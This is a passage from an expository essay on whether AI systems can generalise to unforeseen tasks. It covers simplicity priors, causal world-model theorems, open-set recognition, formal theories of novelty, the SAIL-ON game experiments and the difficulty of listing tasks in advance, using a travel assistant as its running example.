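The most developed reply to the theorem is that real tasks tend to have simple structure, and learning systems can be biased towards simple solutions too. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all random data is incompressible. If every string of labels is equally likely, the probability that a program can shorten one by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000, however long the string.

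Goldblum and colleagues first checked whether real labels are compressible by training neural networks on tables of data from many fields and on two standard collections of small photographs. A trained network can be used to compress the labels, because someone who has the network and the inputs needs only a little extra information to recover the labels. For most of the tables and for both photograph collections, the compressed network and the extra information together took up far less space than the labels alone, which would almost never happen with random labels.

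Compressibility matters because it limits how far a model's error on new cases can exceed its error in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on its $n$ training cases, $R(h)$ is its population error, and $K_p(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Suppose a filter has trained on 40,000 emails and $\delta$ is 0.05. If its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, its error on new email can be at most about 9 percentage points higher than in training. If the program takes 100,000 bits, the limit is 93 points, which says almost nothing.

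To find out whether a network built for one kind of data could learn another, they turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements into a small image, with one pixel per column. They trained convolutional networks on these images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, but neighbouring columns in a table need not be related. The networks still learned to predict the labels well, and the simplicity bound accounted for most of their performance.

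Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so the preference comes partly from the design of the network.

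These experiments are good evidence against treating all labellings as equally likely, but weaker evidence that a trained assistant will handle a new kind of request. The convolutional networks trained separately on labelled data from each table, so the result shows that one design can learn many tasks, not that learning about airline delays prepares a network to predict clicks. People had also collected the datasets for machine learning, presumably because they expected to find a pattern. Models also can't do every simple task. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation per input, which prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

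Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument from simplicity. In his view, that argument assumes a distribution that favours short programs and then finds that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorem. His reply seems logically correct, but Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence about the data people actually use, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore that evidence.

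### Simple in which language?

A learner that prefers short programs still needs a programming language in which to measure their length. The choice of language matters little in the long run if the learner only predicts a sequence it cannot influence. An ideal predictor that favours short programs makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence a program can generate, and changing the language raises that limit by at most a fixed number. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this guarantee does not extend to agents that choose actions.

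AIXI is a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by simplicity and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, provided that the agent and the measure use the same language. Leike and Hutter construct another language in which it does terribly. They find the first action AIXI takes under the original weights, then describe an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. The new weighting gives this environment 99.9% of the total and shares the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the original proportions, so every computable environment still has some weight, as the definition requires. Under this weighting, AIXI with its original weights scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins differently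 scores at least 0.999.

A similar construction can bring any computable policy, which is any rule for acting that a program could follow, as close as desired to the top score, even a policy of doing nothing. The construction gives most of the weight to an environment where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent that starts out believing in this environment will follow the policy as long as doing so brings some reward, so it will never discover that the penalty isn't real. A predictor would eventually correct its mistake because it sees the next item in the sequence whatever it does.

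These agents also can't be ranked without weighting the environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy weakly dominates another over all computable environments, because for any two policies that act differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second from the moment they diverge.

Leike and Hutter call their own languages unnatural, and nobody would choose one to test a real system. But it is hard to say what makes a language natural. One could require that it translate easily to and from some standard language, although somebody would then have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter report that Müller's earlier attempt to derive a natural choice mathematically failed because the distribution Müller was looking for does not exist.

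### What must a system know to generalise?

Theorists have also worked out what a system must have learned if it already performs well across a range of situations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. A causal model specifies which things influence which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions are always the best possible, the model is exact.

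A ship's captain might use a barometer to decide whether to leave port. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading is a good guide. If someone tampers with the barometer, the reading changes but the weather does not. A captain who knows only that low readings go with storms will make bad decisions, whereas one who knows what causes what can ignore the reading. In the proof, someone presents an agent with mixtures of such changes and adjusts the proportions until its decision flips. These flip points reveal the probabilities the agent is acting on, and with enough of them, someone can reconstruct the model.

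The theorem holds for almost all causal models, with exceptions for exact numerical coincidences, but it makes some substantial assumptions.

- *The agent knows about each shift and copes with changes to every relevant variable.* A captain whose barometer nobody ever touches can rely on the correlation. An agent that copes with only some shifts may need only part of the causal model.
- *The best decision depends on the circumstances.* If staying in port were always best, the captain could do so without knowing anything about the weather.
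- *The decision does not affect the things that determine its success.* The captain's choice does not change the weather, but medical advice changes what a patient does. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions of this second kind.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a range of goals instead of a range of shifts. Their agent can pursue goals that take many steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain length must be close to the best possible. They prove that anyone can then use the agent's choices to recover an approximate world model, which estimates the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent's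 performance gets closer to the best possible.

For example, suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals for ten presses. The first is that the door opens at most $r$ times, and the second is that it opens more than $r$ times. When $r = 6$, the second goal is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 0.65. When $r = 7$, the first goal is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 0.62. A good agent therefore switches to the first goal at $r = 7$, which shows that it treats the door as opening about 70% of the time. More presses would give a finer estimate.

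This argument depends on long goals. An agent whose goals each take a single step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so its choices may reveal very little. The theorem also assumes a finite set of states that the agent can fully observe, rules that stay the same, and a way to get from any state to any other. If the rules change, an accurate model of the old ones may be useless. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see everything, which is closer to the case of an assistant that doesn't know its user has kidney disease.

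Both theorems show that a system that performs well across these ranges of shifts or goals must, in effect, encode a model of what they have in common, even if it memorises a separate response to each. Neither shows that any particular training method will produce such a system. The experimenter doesn't need to list the goals, because they can be any combination of known states. But somebody still has to specify the states, or the variables in the causal model, and a new use may involve something they left out.

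A claim that a system is general therefore depends on the structure its tasks are assumed to share. How much structure real uses share has to be determined by experiment. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, cites the well-replicated finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. He asks whether AI systems must show the same pattern as they improve, or whether they could become more powerful without becoming more general. The mathematics does not rule out the second possibility.

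## How can a situation nobody foresaw be described?

A list can't describe unforeseen situations, because somebody foresaw everything on it. Researchers have looked for a rule that classifies each situation as familiar or new when it arises. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, compare this to defining a shape by an equation. Anyone can use $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ to check whether a given point lies on a circle, even without a way to draw the circle. They also argue that a method for generating novelties can never be complete, because everything it can build from its stock of parts and changes is itself a closed world.

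Such a rule needs something to compare the new situation with and a way to measure the difference. The simplest version compares the situation with a set of categories.

### Categories missing from training

A classifier that has learned only frogs, birds and dogs has to give one of those labels to a raccoon. In open-set recognition, a system must label the categories it knows and reject everything else as unknown. In 2013, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They pointed out that a standard classifier of the time, the support vector machine, draws a boundary between dogs and other animals and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data. They called the region far from the training data open space. If $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere,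 the open space risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $O$ is the open space and $S_O$ is a larger region that also includes the training examples of dogs. The risk is the share of the "dog" region that lies in open space. Their remedy was to add a second boundary parallel to the first, so that "dog" covers a slab instead of half of all possible images.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

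$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. In one experiment, classifiers were trained to recognise 12 people, then tested on photographs of those people mixed with impostors. With 30 people in the test, openness was $1 - \sqrt{24/42}$, or about 24%. With 94 people it was 52%. All the classifiers did well without impostors, but as the number of impostors grew, the ordinary support vector machines fell far behind those with the second boundary.

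Other researchers have changed the formula. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, show that the original can give a negative result, such as about −5% for 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 11% for the same example. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) uses $1 - \sqrt{N/M}$, where $N$ is the number of known classes and $M$ the number in the test. That version would put the test with 30 people at 37% instead of 24%, so a figure for openness is hard to interpret without its formula.

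Openness doesn't determine how hard a problem is. In *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting*, neural networks learned six categories of photograph and were then tested with unknown categories as well. Raising the number of unknown categories from 20 to 200 increased openness from 52% to 83% by the paper's formula, yet the performance of all three methods stayed stable. The extra categories may have been no harder to tell apart from the six known ones.

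A tester can calculate openness because the tester chose which categories to hide, but nobody can count all the categories that a system in use might meet. Scheirer and colleagues note that for almost any unconstrained problem, the number of testing classes can grow rapidly and openness approaches 100%. Every general assistant would then get much the same figure. The count also depends on how finely the categories are divided. For an assistant that books travel, "booking a room" could be one kind of request, or it could be three if hotels, hostels and monasteries are counted separately.

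Unlike photographs, requests to an assistant usually come with a description. Geng and colleagues distinguish *unknown unknown* classes, about which a system has no information, from *unknown known* classes, for which it has a description but no examples. A traveller who wants to buy a plane seat for a cello will say so, which makes the request an unknown known if the assistant has never handled a similar one. Facts the traveller doesn't mention remain wholly unknown.

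### New in the world, in the data or to the system

Something can be new to a system without being new to the world, as the raccoon was to the classifier. The framework of Boult and colleagues distinguishes the places where something can be new. The travel assistant can illustrate its five parts.

- *The world.* The world state $w_t$ contains whatever is relevant to the task at time $t$, such as flights, fares, border rules and the finances of airlines.
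- *Perception.* The system never has direct access to the world. A perceptual operator $P$ turns the world state into an observation, $x_t = P(w_t)$. For the assistant, the observations are replies from booking sites and messages from the user.
- *The internal state.* A recognition function combines the observation with the system's current state to produce a new state and an action. Some internal states may be reserved for inputs that the system identifies as new.
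- *Experience.* The record $E_t$ holds every world state the system has met so far. It is separate from the system's memory, so it includes states that the system has forgotten.
- *Dissimilarity.* One function, $D_w$, measures how much two world states differ, and another, $D_o$, measures how much they differ as observed. Both depend on the task, and each has a threshold below which two states count as the same.

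A world state $w'$ is a *world novelty* if it differs enough from everything in the record:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

It is an *observation novelty* if the same holds for $D_o$ and its threshold $\delta_o$. It is an *agent novelty* if the system identifies the observation as new or cannot match it to any of its internal states. The three kinds of novelty do not always occur together.

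| Case | New in the world | New as observed | Identified as new by the assistant | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A railway sells tickets that expire after an hour, and the assistant checks with the user before buying one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |
| An airline has run out of money, but its flights are listed as usual | Yes | No | No | Imperceptible |
| A booking site starts writing dates in a different order, and the assistant reports an unfamiliar timetable | No | Yes | Yes | Faux |
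| A site announces a new entry permit, and the assistant books as before | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored |

The names can overlap. The assistant also ignores the airline's insolvency, since it has no way of noticing it.

Novelty in this sense differs from rarity. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is an outlier within a company but is not novel to someone who knows about it. They also separate novelty from surprise, which comes from something improbable in its context. If a customer who always travels by train asks for a helicopter, the request is surprising but not novel to an assistant that has booked helicopters for other people.

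The framework doesn't require a list of situations, but somebody still has to choose what to compare and how large a difference counts as novel. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, describe an agent whose model of the world gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km. A missile that travels 51 km is technically novel to this agent, although such small variations are normal. Boult and colleagues accept that any task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each choice of spaces, functions and thresholds. They also warn against deciding too early what matters to a task, because a new world state may affect the task in unpredictable ways.

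A later generalisation has the same limit. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) replaces the separate spaces for world, perception and agent with one general kind of space that has a dissimilarity measure. This approach works as long as the space and the measure capture the novelty of interest. If the travel assistant's developers leave airline finances out of the world state, an insolvent airline looks identical to a solvent one in that state, and no dissimilarity threshold will separate them.

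### Novelty that makes no difference

Many novelties are harmless. For example, a new airline may appear on a booking site and sell tickets that work like everyone else's. Boult and colleagues separate such cases from the ones that matter by using regret, here meaning how far an action falls short of the best possible one. They call a novelty *managed* if it causes little regret.

Researchers often use "nuisance novelty" for something similar. Chadwick and colleagues apply the term to the 51 km missile because it would probably make no difference to the agent. In the original framework, however, a *nuisance novelty* is one where two kinds of regret disagree. World regret compares the system's action with the best action given full knowledge, and observation regret compares it with the best action given what the system could observe. If the assistant books the cheapest flight and the airline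 turns out to be insolvent, world regret is high because the traveller is stranded. Observation regret may be zero, since nothing on the screen favoured another flight. Boult and colleagues say evaluations should avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring, because the result depends on information the system didn't have.

An experiment with a simulated cart shows that a large novelty can be harmless. The agent had to keep a pole upright on the cart by pushing the cart left or right. It planned each push by simulating the next moment, and the researchers changed the physics without updating the agent's simulation. They measured how dissimilar the new situation was by how far the agent's predictions were from what happened. Changing the strength of the push made the predictions worse, but within a wide range the agent kept the pole up just as well. Changes to gravity and to the length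 of the pole were also harmless. But a steady sideways force reduced performance, and the drop grew with the difference between the real force and the one the agent assumed. The sideways force affected which way the agent should push, whereas the other changes mostly did not.

The travel assistant therefore has to decide which changes to ask the user about as well as detect them, because asking about every new airline and redesigned web page would be tiresome, and never asking would sometimes leave people stranded. Liu and colleagues think that a system has to characterise a novelty before it can choose a response, and that this takes a good deal of existing knowledge. For example, a self-driving car can work out whether an unfamiliar object is moving and whether the object is on the road. If it can't, it needs a default response, such as slowing down. The travel assistant's default might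 be to ask the user before paying.

### Eight kinds of change

In 2019, DARPA started a programme called SAIL-ON to develop systems that cope with novelty. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) report in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* that the programme concentrated on novelty that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. A working group sorted such novelties into eight levels by which element of the world changes. At each level, the change may be a new class of thing, a new attribute or a new representation.

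| Level | What changes | Example for a travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | An airline sells a ticket that its holder can auction |
| 2. Agents | Things with a will of their own | Automated brokers start competing for the same seats |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | Hotels begin to change the price while a customer is paying |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | An airline moves to an airport 60 km from its partner's |
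| 5. Interactions | How behaviours affect several things | Cancelling a flight now cancels the hotel as well |
| 6. Environments | Constraints on everything | A country limits the number of visitors per day |
| 7. Goals | What other agents want | A hotel wants guests to cancel so that it can resell their rooms during a festival |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Volcanic ash closes the airspace |

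Doctor and colleagues call the sixth level of the hierarchy "rules", while Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, call it "environments" and swap levels 4 and 5.

Chadwick and colleagues say that higher levels of the hierarchy are more complex in one sense but not necessarily harder to detect or deal with. They also say that some novelties fit more than one level and that the hierarchy may not cover everything. Their examples show that the boundaries can be unclear. They class a broken sensor as a change in relations if it sends no data, but as a change in interactions if it sends false data. They class the sudden arrival of an enemy fighter jet as an event, even though events are supposed to be changes that no agent causes.

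A developer can use the table as a prompt to look in eight places instead of one. It gives no probability for any level, though, so the developer can't use it to decide whether to spend the next month on ash clouds or on brokers. It also doesn't supply new instances. Somebody had to think of the examples in the right-hand column, so a developer who tests all eight has prepared for eight foreseen situations.

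For a general assistant, a more serious omission is any change to the system's own task. Chadwick and colleagues say that the goal of the agent under test should not change, because that would defeat the purpose of the experiment. This makes sense for a fighter jet with one mission, but the travel assistant's next user may want help contesting a fine or writing a eulogy for the funeral they are flying to. One could class this as level 7, a change in what another agent wants, but the new goal also changes what counts as success. Boult and colleagues define both dissimilarity and regret for a given task, so a new kind of request needs its own measures before anyone can say how new a situation is or how badly the system handled it.

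### Experiments with unannounced changes

SAIL-ON tested its agents by changing a familiar game without warning. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* how their agent did at Monopoly in an independent evaluation. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluators introduced a change in one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. The developers didn't know what the possible changes were. Their agent tracked quantities such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, updated them when they changed, and chose moves by estimating the value of the position one step ahead.

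A trial counted as a successful detection if the agent reported the novelty after it appeared and raised no false alarm before then. The evaluators rated each type of change as easy, medium or hard.

| Type of change | Novelty detected (% of trials) | Games won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 |
| New classes of object or action (easy / medium / hard) | 40 / 47 / 48 | 71 / 65 / 29 |
| New attributes, such as rents (easy / medium / hard) | 90 / 90 / 75 | 70 / 94 / 62 |
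| New representation, such as the order of properties (easy / medium / hard) | 52 / 32 / 32 | 75 / 78 / 82 |

The agent was best at detecting changes in attributes, the kind of quantity its designers had built it to track. Better detection did not mean more wins. The agent missed two thirds of the hard changes in representation and still won more games than usual. It detected almost half of the hard new classes but won only 29% of those games, barely above the 25% expected of one of four equal players. The best competing agent won 43% under the same conditions, although no competitor had won more than 64% of ordinary games. Skill at the ordinary game therefore poorly predicted which agent would cope best with this kind of novelty. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues couldn't say what had gone wrong because the evaluators kept the changes secret.

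Gamage and colleagues used the programme's hierarchy to build a test in the video game Angry Birds, where the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. They designed one novelty for each level of the hierarchy and applied it to five physical situations, such as rolling or falling objects. They compared 11 agents with 47 inexperienced human players. The people detected the novelty in 96% of trials, usually on the first task where it appeared. Four agents had to detect it for themselves, and the best did so in about 45% of trials. This was a poor result, because the researchers had designed the tasks so that earlier solutions would fail once the novelty was introduced.

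The researchers told two of the learning agents when the change occurred, and these agents adapted well to several novelties. When some objects became magnetic, they eventually solved 75% and 72% of the tasks, compared with 69% for people, although the agents had 40 tasks to adapt and people had four. When the slingshot moved from the left side of the screen to the right, people solved 97% of the later tasks and the agents solved none. With gravity inverted, people solved 92%, and the best agent, which fired at random, solved 3%. Gamage and colleagues explain that the adaptive agents planned the birds' paths with a supplied program based on the usual physics. The agents could learn to choose different targets, but they couldn't correct this program.

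Neither the Monopoly agent nor any of the 11 Angry Birds agents was a language model, so their scores are not evidence about current assistants. The causes of the failures may still be instructive. For example, a travel assistant could learn to prefer different airlines but keep failing because the software that calculates its connection times is out of date.

### When nobody can inspect the system's experience

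Whether a situation is new depends on all of a system's experience, including experience from outside the test. The human participants had never seen a fan in Angry Birds, but they had presumably felt wind and played with magnets, so much of what was new to the agents was familiar to the participants.

Researchers know exactly which worlds the cart-and-pole agent encountered in training, but the record $E_t$ for an assistant trained on much of the web is too large to inspect, and it isn't clear what belongs in it. The training data probably include thousands of reports about the ash cloud that closed European airspace in 2010. The assistant has never had to rebook anyone because of ash, but some of those reports may describe how airlines did it. Boult and colleagues define experience as the world states a system has encountered, and they don't settle whether a written description of one counts.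 They say that in general only an oracle with access to both the record and the true measure of dissimilarity can determine that something is novel. An unusual test may therefore be new to the developer who invents it without being new to the assistant, a possibility Chollet described.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Engineers who assess automated driving classify scenarios by what they know rather than by what the vehicle has experienced. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera misreads a reflection. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can't list the scenarios in the two unknown areas, but they can say what should happen to them.

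Engineers shrink the unknown-unsafe area in two steps. First, they search for hazardous scenarios with simulations, test tracks and long drives on public roads, and each one they find moves from unknown to known. Then they improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive, until the scenario is safe or the remaining risk is acceptable. A growing list of known hazards may therefore be a sign of progress, but it doesn't show how much remains undiscovered. Engineers can only estimate that, for instance from how often random drives still turn up something new. The unknown-unsafe area can also grow again, for example when electric scooters appear on the streets or a software update introduces a new weakness.

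The same steps work for some of the travel assistant's failures. After an insolvent airline strands the first traveller, the developer can add a check on airlines' finances and stop the assistant from booking with carriers that fail it. But a car has one function, and people broadly agree on what a crash is. An assistant's scenarios are harder to place in a single area because their safety may depend on facts about the user. An overnight connection through a certain country is safe for most travellers, and a developer who has tested it many times would put it in the known-safe area, but a traveller carrying a prescription medicine that is illegal there could be arrested.

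## Why can the set of tasks not be written down in advance?

A developer with a complete list of the tasks people will ask of a system could test every one and would never meet an unforeseen request. Five reasons are commonly given for thinking that nobody can write such a list: tasks have no natural unit, they combine in too many ways, people invent new ones after release, requests may leave out facts that matter, and every list reflects what its authors expected. Some of these reasons rule out only a list, which a rule that generates the tasks could replace, while others count against any description written in advance.

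### What counts as one task?

Listing tasks requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", since the model produces a translation by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. If the use is next-token prediction, the model does only one task. If the use is social media, the model looks very general, but by the same standard the code that encrypts the messages is even more general, because so many other services use encryption.

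El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, using the functions in its programming interface as a guide. They admit that this is not fully rigorous. A language model whose interface offers only next-token prediction would count as specialised, although its users can type in a request for a contract or a poem. They also discuss a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined a general system by how much money it makes. They point out that, by that definition, the trading software of the investment company BlackRock would be far more general than any language model.

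Other writers have looked for a principled unit for counting tasks. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) calls for a theory of tasks that is independent of the learner and based on measurable physical features of the environment. This might work for a robot that pours coffee, but it is hard to say which physical features separate a eulogy from a wedding speech. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) suggests treating two tasks as distinct if the mathematical description of one cannot be reduced to that of the other. It also accepts that a single task can have several descriptions, so the number of tasks may depend on which description is used.

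A developer can still write a list by choosing a level of detail, but there is a trade-off between covering every task and describing each one clearly enough to test. "Respond to a request" covers everything but is too vague to test. "Translate a Portuguese tenancy agreement for someone about to sign it" is clear enough, but nobody could finish a list at that level of detail.

### Four ways to decide whether a system is general

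The question became a legal one when the European Union drafted its AI Act, which was designed around systems with an identifiable purpose. In a survey of European start-ups, 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition and another 13% were unsure. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought the draft might even include linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. They found that the rival definitions all depended on whether a system could do a range of "distinct tasks", and they assessed four ways of deciding this.

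Officials could list tasks and regulate any system that can do a set number of them, such as ten. Existing lists differ widely in detail. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 task statements and another of only 300 broader work activities. In the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them count as two tasks. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. Officials would also have to keep updating their list, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation could limit a system to nine tasks.

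A simple autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but only badly. Regulators could therefore count a task only if the system does it well. They would then have to agree on a measure and a passing score for each task, and developers might understate what their systems can do.

One test of whether a system is general might be adaptability, the ability to take on a new task after seeing few examples or none. The makers of AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 solely to run a fantasy role-playing game, but players found prompts that let them use its other abilities. Uuk and colleagues warn that this test would miss some systems that have no fixed purpose but can't adapt in this way.

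Some abilities, called emergent, appear only when developers make a model larger or train it with more data or computation. Even the developers may not know about all of them, so no one can tie a system that has them to a fixed set of tasks. But regulators can't always identify these systems beforehand, and a system that has shown no emergent abilities may still be general.

Uuk and colleagues propose that passing the threshold on any one of these should be enough, although they think regulators should consider all four together. Adaptability and emergence come closest to not needing a list, because they concern tasks that nobody planned for. But a regulator would still need to supply some new tasks and decide whether they were really distinct from the old ones.

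### Ten facts with five values each

Suppose the right answer to a question can depend on ten facts about the user and the setting, such as age, health, country, budget and urgency, and that each fact has five possible values. The number of different contexts is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

A reviewer working day and night, at one minute per answer, would need more than 18 years to check the answers to that one question.

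A tester may not need to check every combination. If each fact affects the answer separately, the tester can start from one context and change one fact at a time, which takes 41 cases. If facts interact in pairs, as a drug and a disease can, there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total, and each test case covers 45 of them. For groups of three facts, the total rises to 15,000. The number of tests needed becomes unmanageable only if many facts interact at the same time.

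A random sample of contexts can still show the average quality of the answers, but it is poor at finding rare dangers. If exactly one context leads to a dangerous answer, a random sample of 10,000 different contexts has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

These numbers limit testing more than description, because naming the ten facts and their possible values specifies every context without listing each one. It is harder to know which ten facts to name.

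### Uses that appear after release

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that no procedure could list all the uses of a screwdriver, because they are indefinite in number and have no natural order. Whole numbers do have an order, so a procedure can go through them one by one and eventually reach any given number. The paper's main subject is evolution, where a molecule in a bacterium may turn out to have a function that nobody could have stated beforehand. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) go much further, arguing that algorithms cannot deal with an object's uses because nobody can list them in advance. They conclude that only organisms can take advantage of new uses, and that current AI research therefore can't produce true artificial general intelligence.

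Neither inference seems sound. A computer could list every possible English description in order of length and then alphabetically, so any use that can be put into words would eventually appear, along with a vast amount of nonsense. It is harder to pick out the real uses, because a description alone doesn't settle whether a screwdriver can open a paint tin. That depends on the tin. An algorithm also doesn't need a list of the cases it handles. A sorting program, for example, can sort lists that nobody wrote down in advance. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an AI system can find a new use for an object.

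The narrower claim that nobody can pick out the real uses beforehand is harder to dismiss, because the uses of an assistant depend partly on what it can do. Few people would ask a system that only produces text to rebook their flight, but they may start asking once it can operate a web browser. A developer needs to know a system's abilities to predict what people will ask of it, but needs a set of requests to discover those abilities. New products and technologies also constantly create new tasks, as Uuk and colleagues note.

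*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) expresses this kind of growth formally. If $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the set of possibilities for an individual at time $t$, the sequence is open-ended if

$$\mathcal{P}_{t+1} \setminus \mathcal{P}_t \neq \emptyset$$

which means that the next step contains at least one possibility that the present one lacks. New possibilities are within reach of existing ones, an idea that Stuart Kauffman called the "adjacent possible". A developer may therefore be able to guess some of next month's uses. Next year's are harder to guess because they depend on which of next month's catch on.

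Developers can keep updating a list of tasks, and this may be good enough if new uses arrive slowly or resemble old ones. For example, a complaint about being billed for an electric scooter for the whole night may be new, but it belongs to the familiar category of billing complaints. Developers need usage data to find out how often new requests fit old categories.

### Facts that the request leaves out

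Two people can send an assistant the same words and need different answers, so a list of requests isn't a list of tasks. *Extended Intelligence* makes the related point that a change of context can change the task itself. For example, how accurate an answer needs to be can depend on the stakes, and a photograph of a mushroom does not show whether anyone plans to eat it. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for botanists classifying irises, but that a person who intends to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more.

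A tester who knows that a missing fact is relevant can add it to the description of the task, as in "identify this mushroom for someone who wants to cook it", though each added fact multiplies the number of contexts. The tester can't add a fact whose relevance nobody has noticed. Until somebody discovers that a traveller's medicine is illegal in the country where they change planes, a tester has no reason to mention the traveller's luggage in a question about flights.

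### The museum of everything

In 2021, Raji and colleagues used a Sesame Street book from 1974 to criticise benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities. In the book, Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall" until he reaches a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. Their objection concerned construct validity, or how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure. A collection of photographs may be a valid test of recognising dogs and musical instruments without being a valid test of "visual understanding".

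ImageNet was one of their two main cases. Its creators took its categories from 12 branches of WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that people in another field had built for another purpose. The categories ranged from specific breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". Researchers who analysed the 2011 version traced 45% of the photographs to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India. Other researchers found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures, even for everyday things such as spices.

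The other case was GLUE, a benchmark for "general-purpose" language understanding. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They ruled tasks out for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for systems to improve. The eight or nine remaining tasks only required systems to classify sentences or pairs of sentences. They included nothing on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what a speaker means, and did not properly test negation. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

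The details of this critique are dated because benchmark builders have since assembled much larger collections of tasks, including BIG-bench. Raji and colleagues anticipated this and argued that adding more tasks would not solve the problem they described. But a small set of tasks could represent a much larger one if its builders sampled from a known population, or if success on some tasks predicted success on others.

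Raji and colleagues' best evidence is that benchmark builders picked tasks that were easy to obtain, without a theory of the ability they wanted to measure. This criticism can apply to a list of any length, but it is about how people have chosen tasks and doesn't prove that a good choice is impossible. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as audits, deliberate attempts to make a system fail and close analysis of its errors.

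Even a carefully compiled list reflects its purpose. O\*NET's task statements describe occupations, so a request for help apologising to a sister has no obvious place among them. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find unusual uses for objects, but it also leaves some uses out. One of the prompts used to build it calls for six uses of each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and excludes any that are too rare to matter in practice. This probably keeps out silly suggestions, but also the uses that would be hardest to foresee.

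### A finite set of parts

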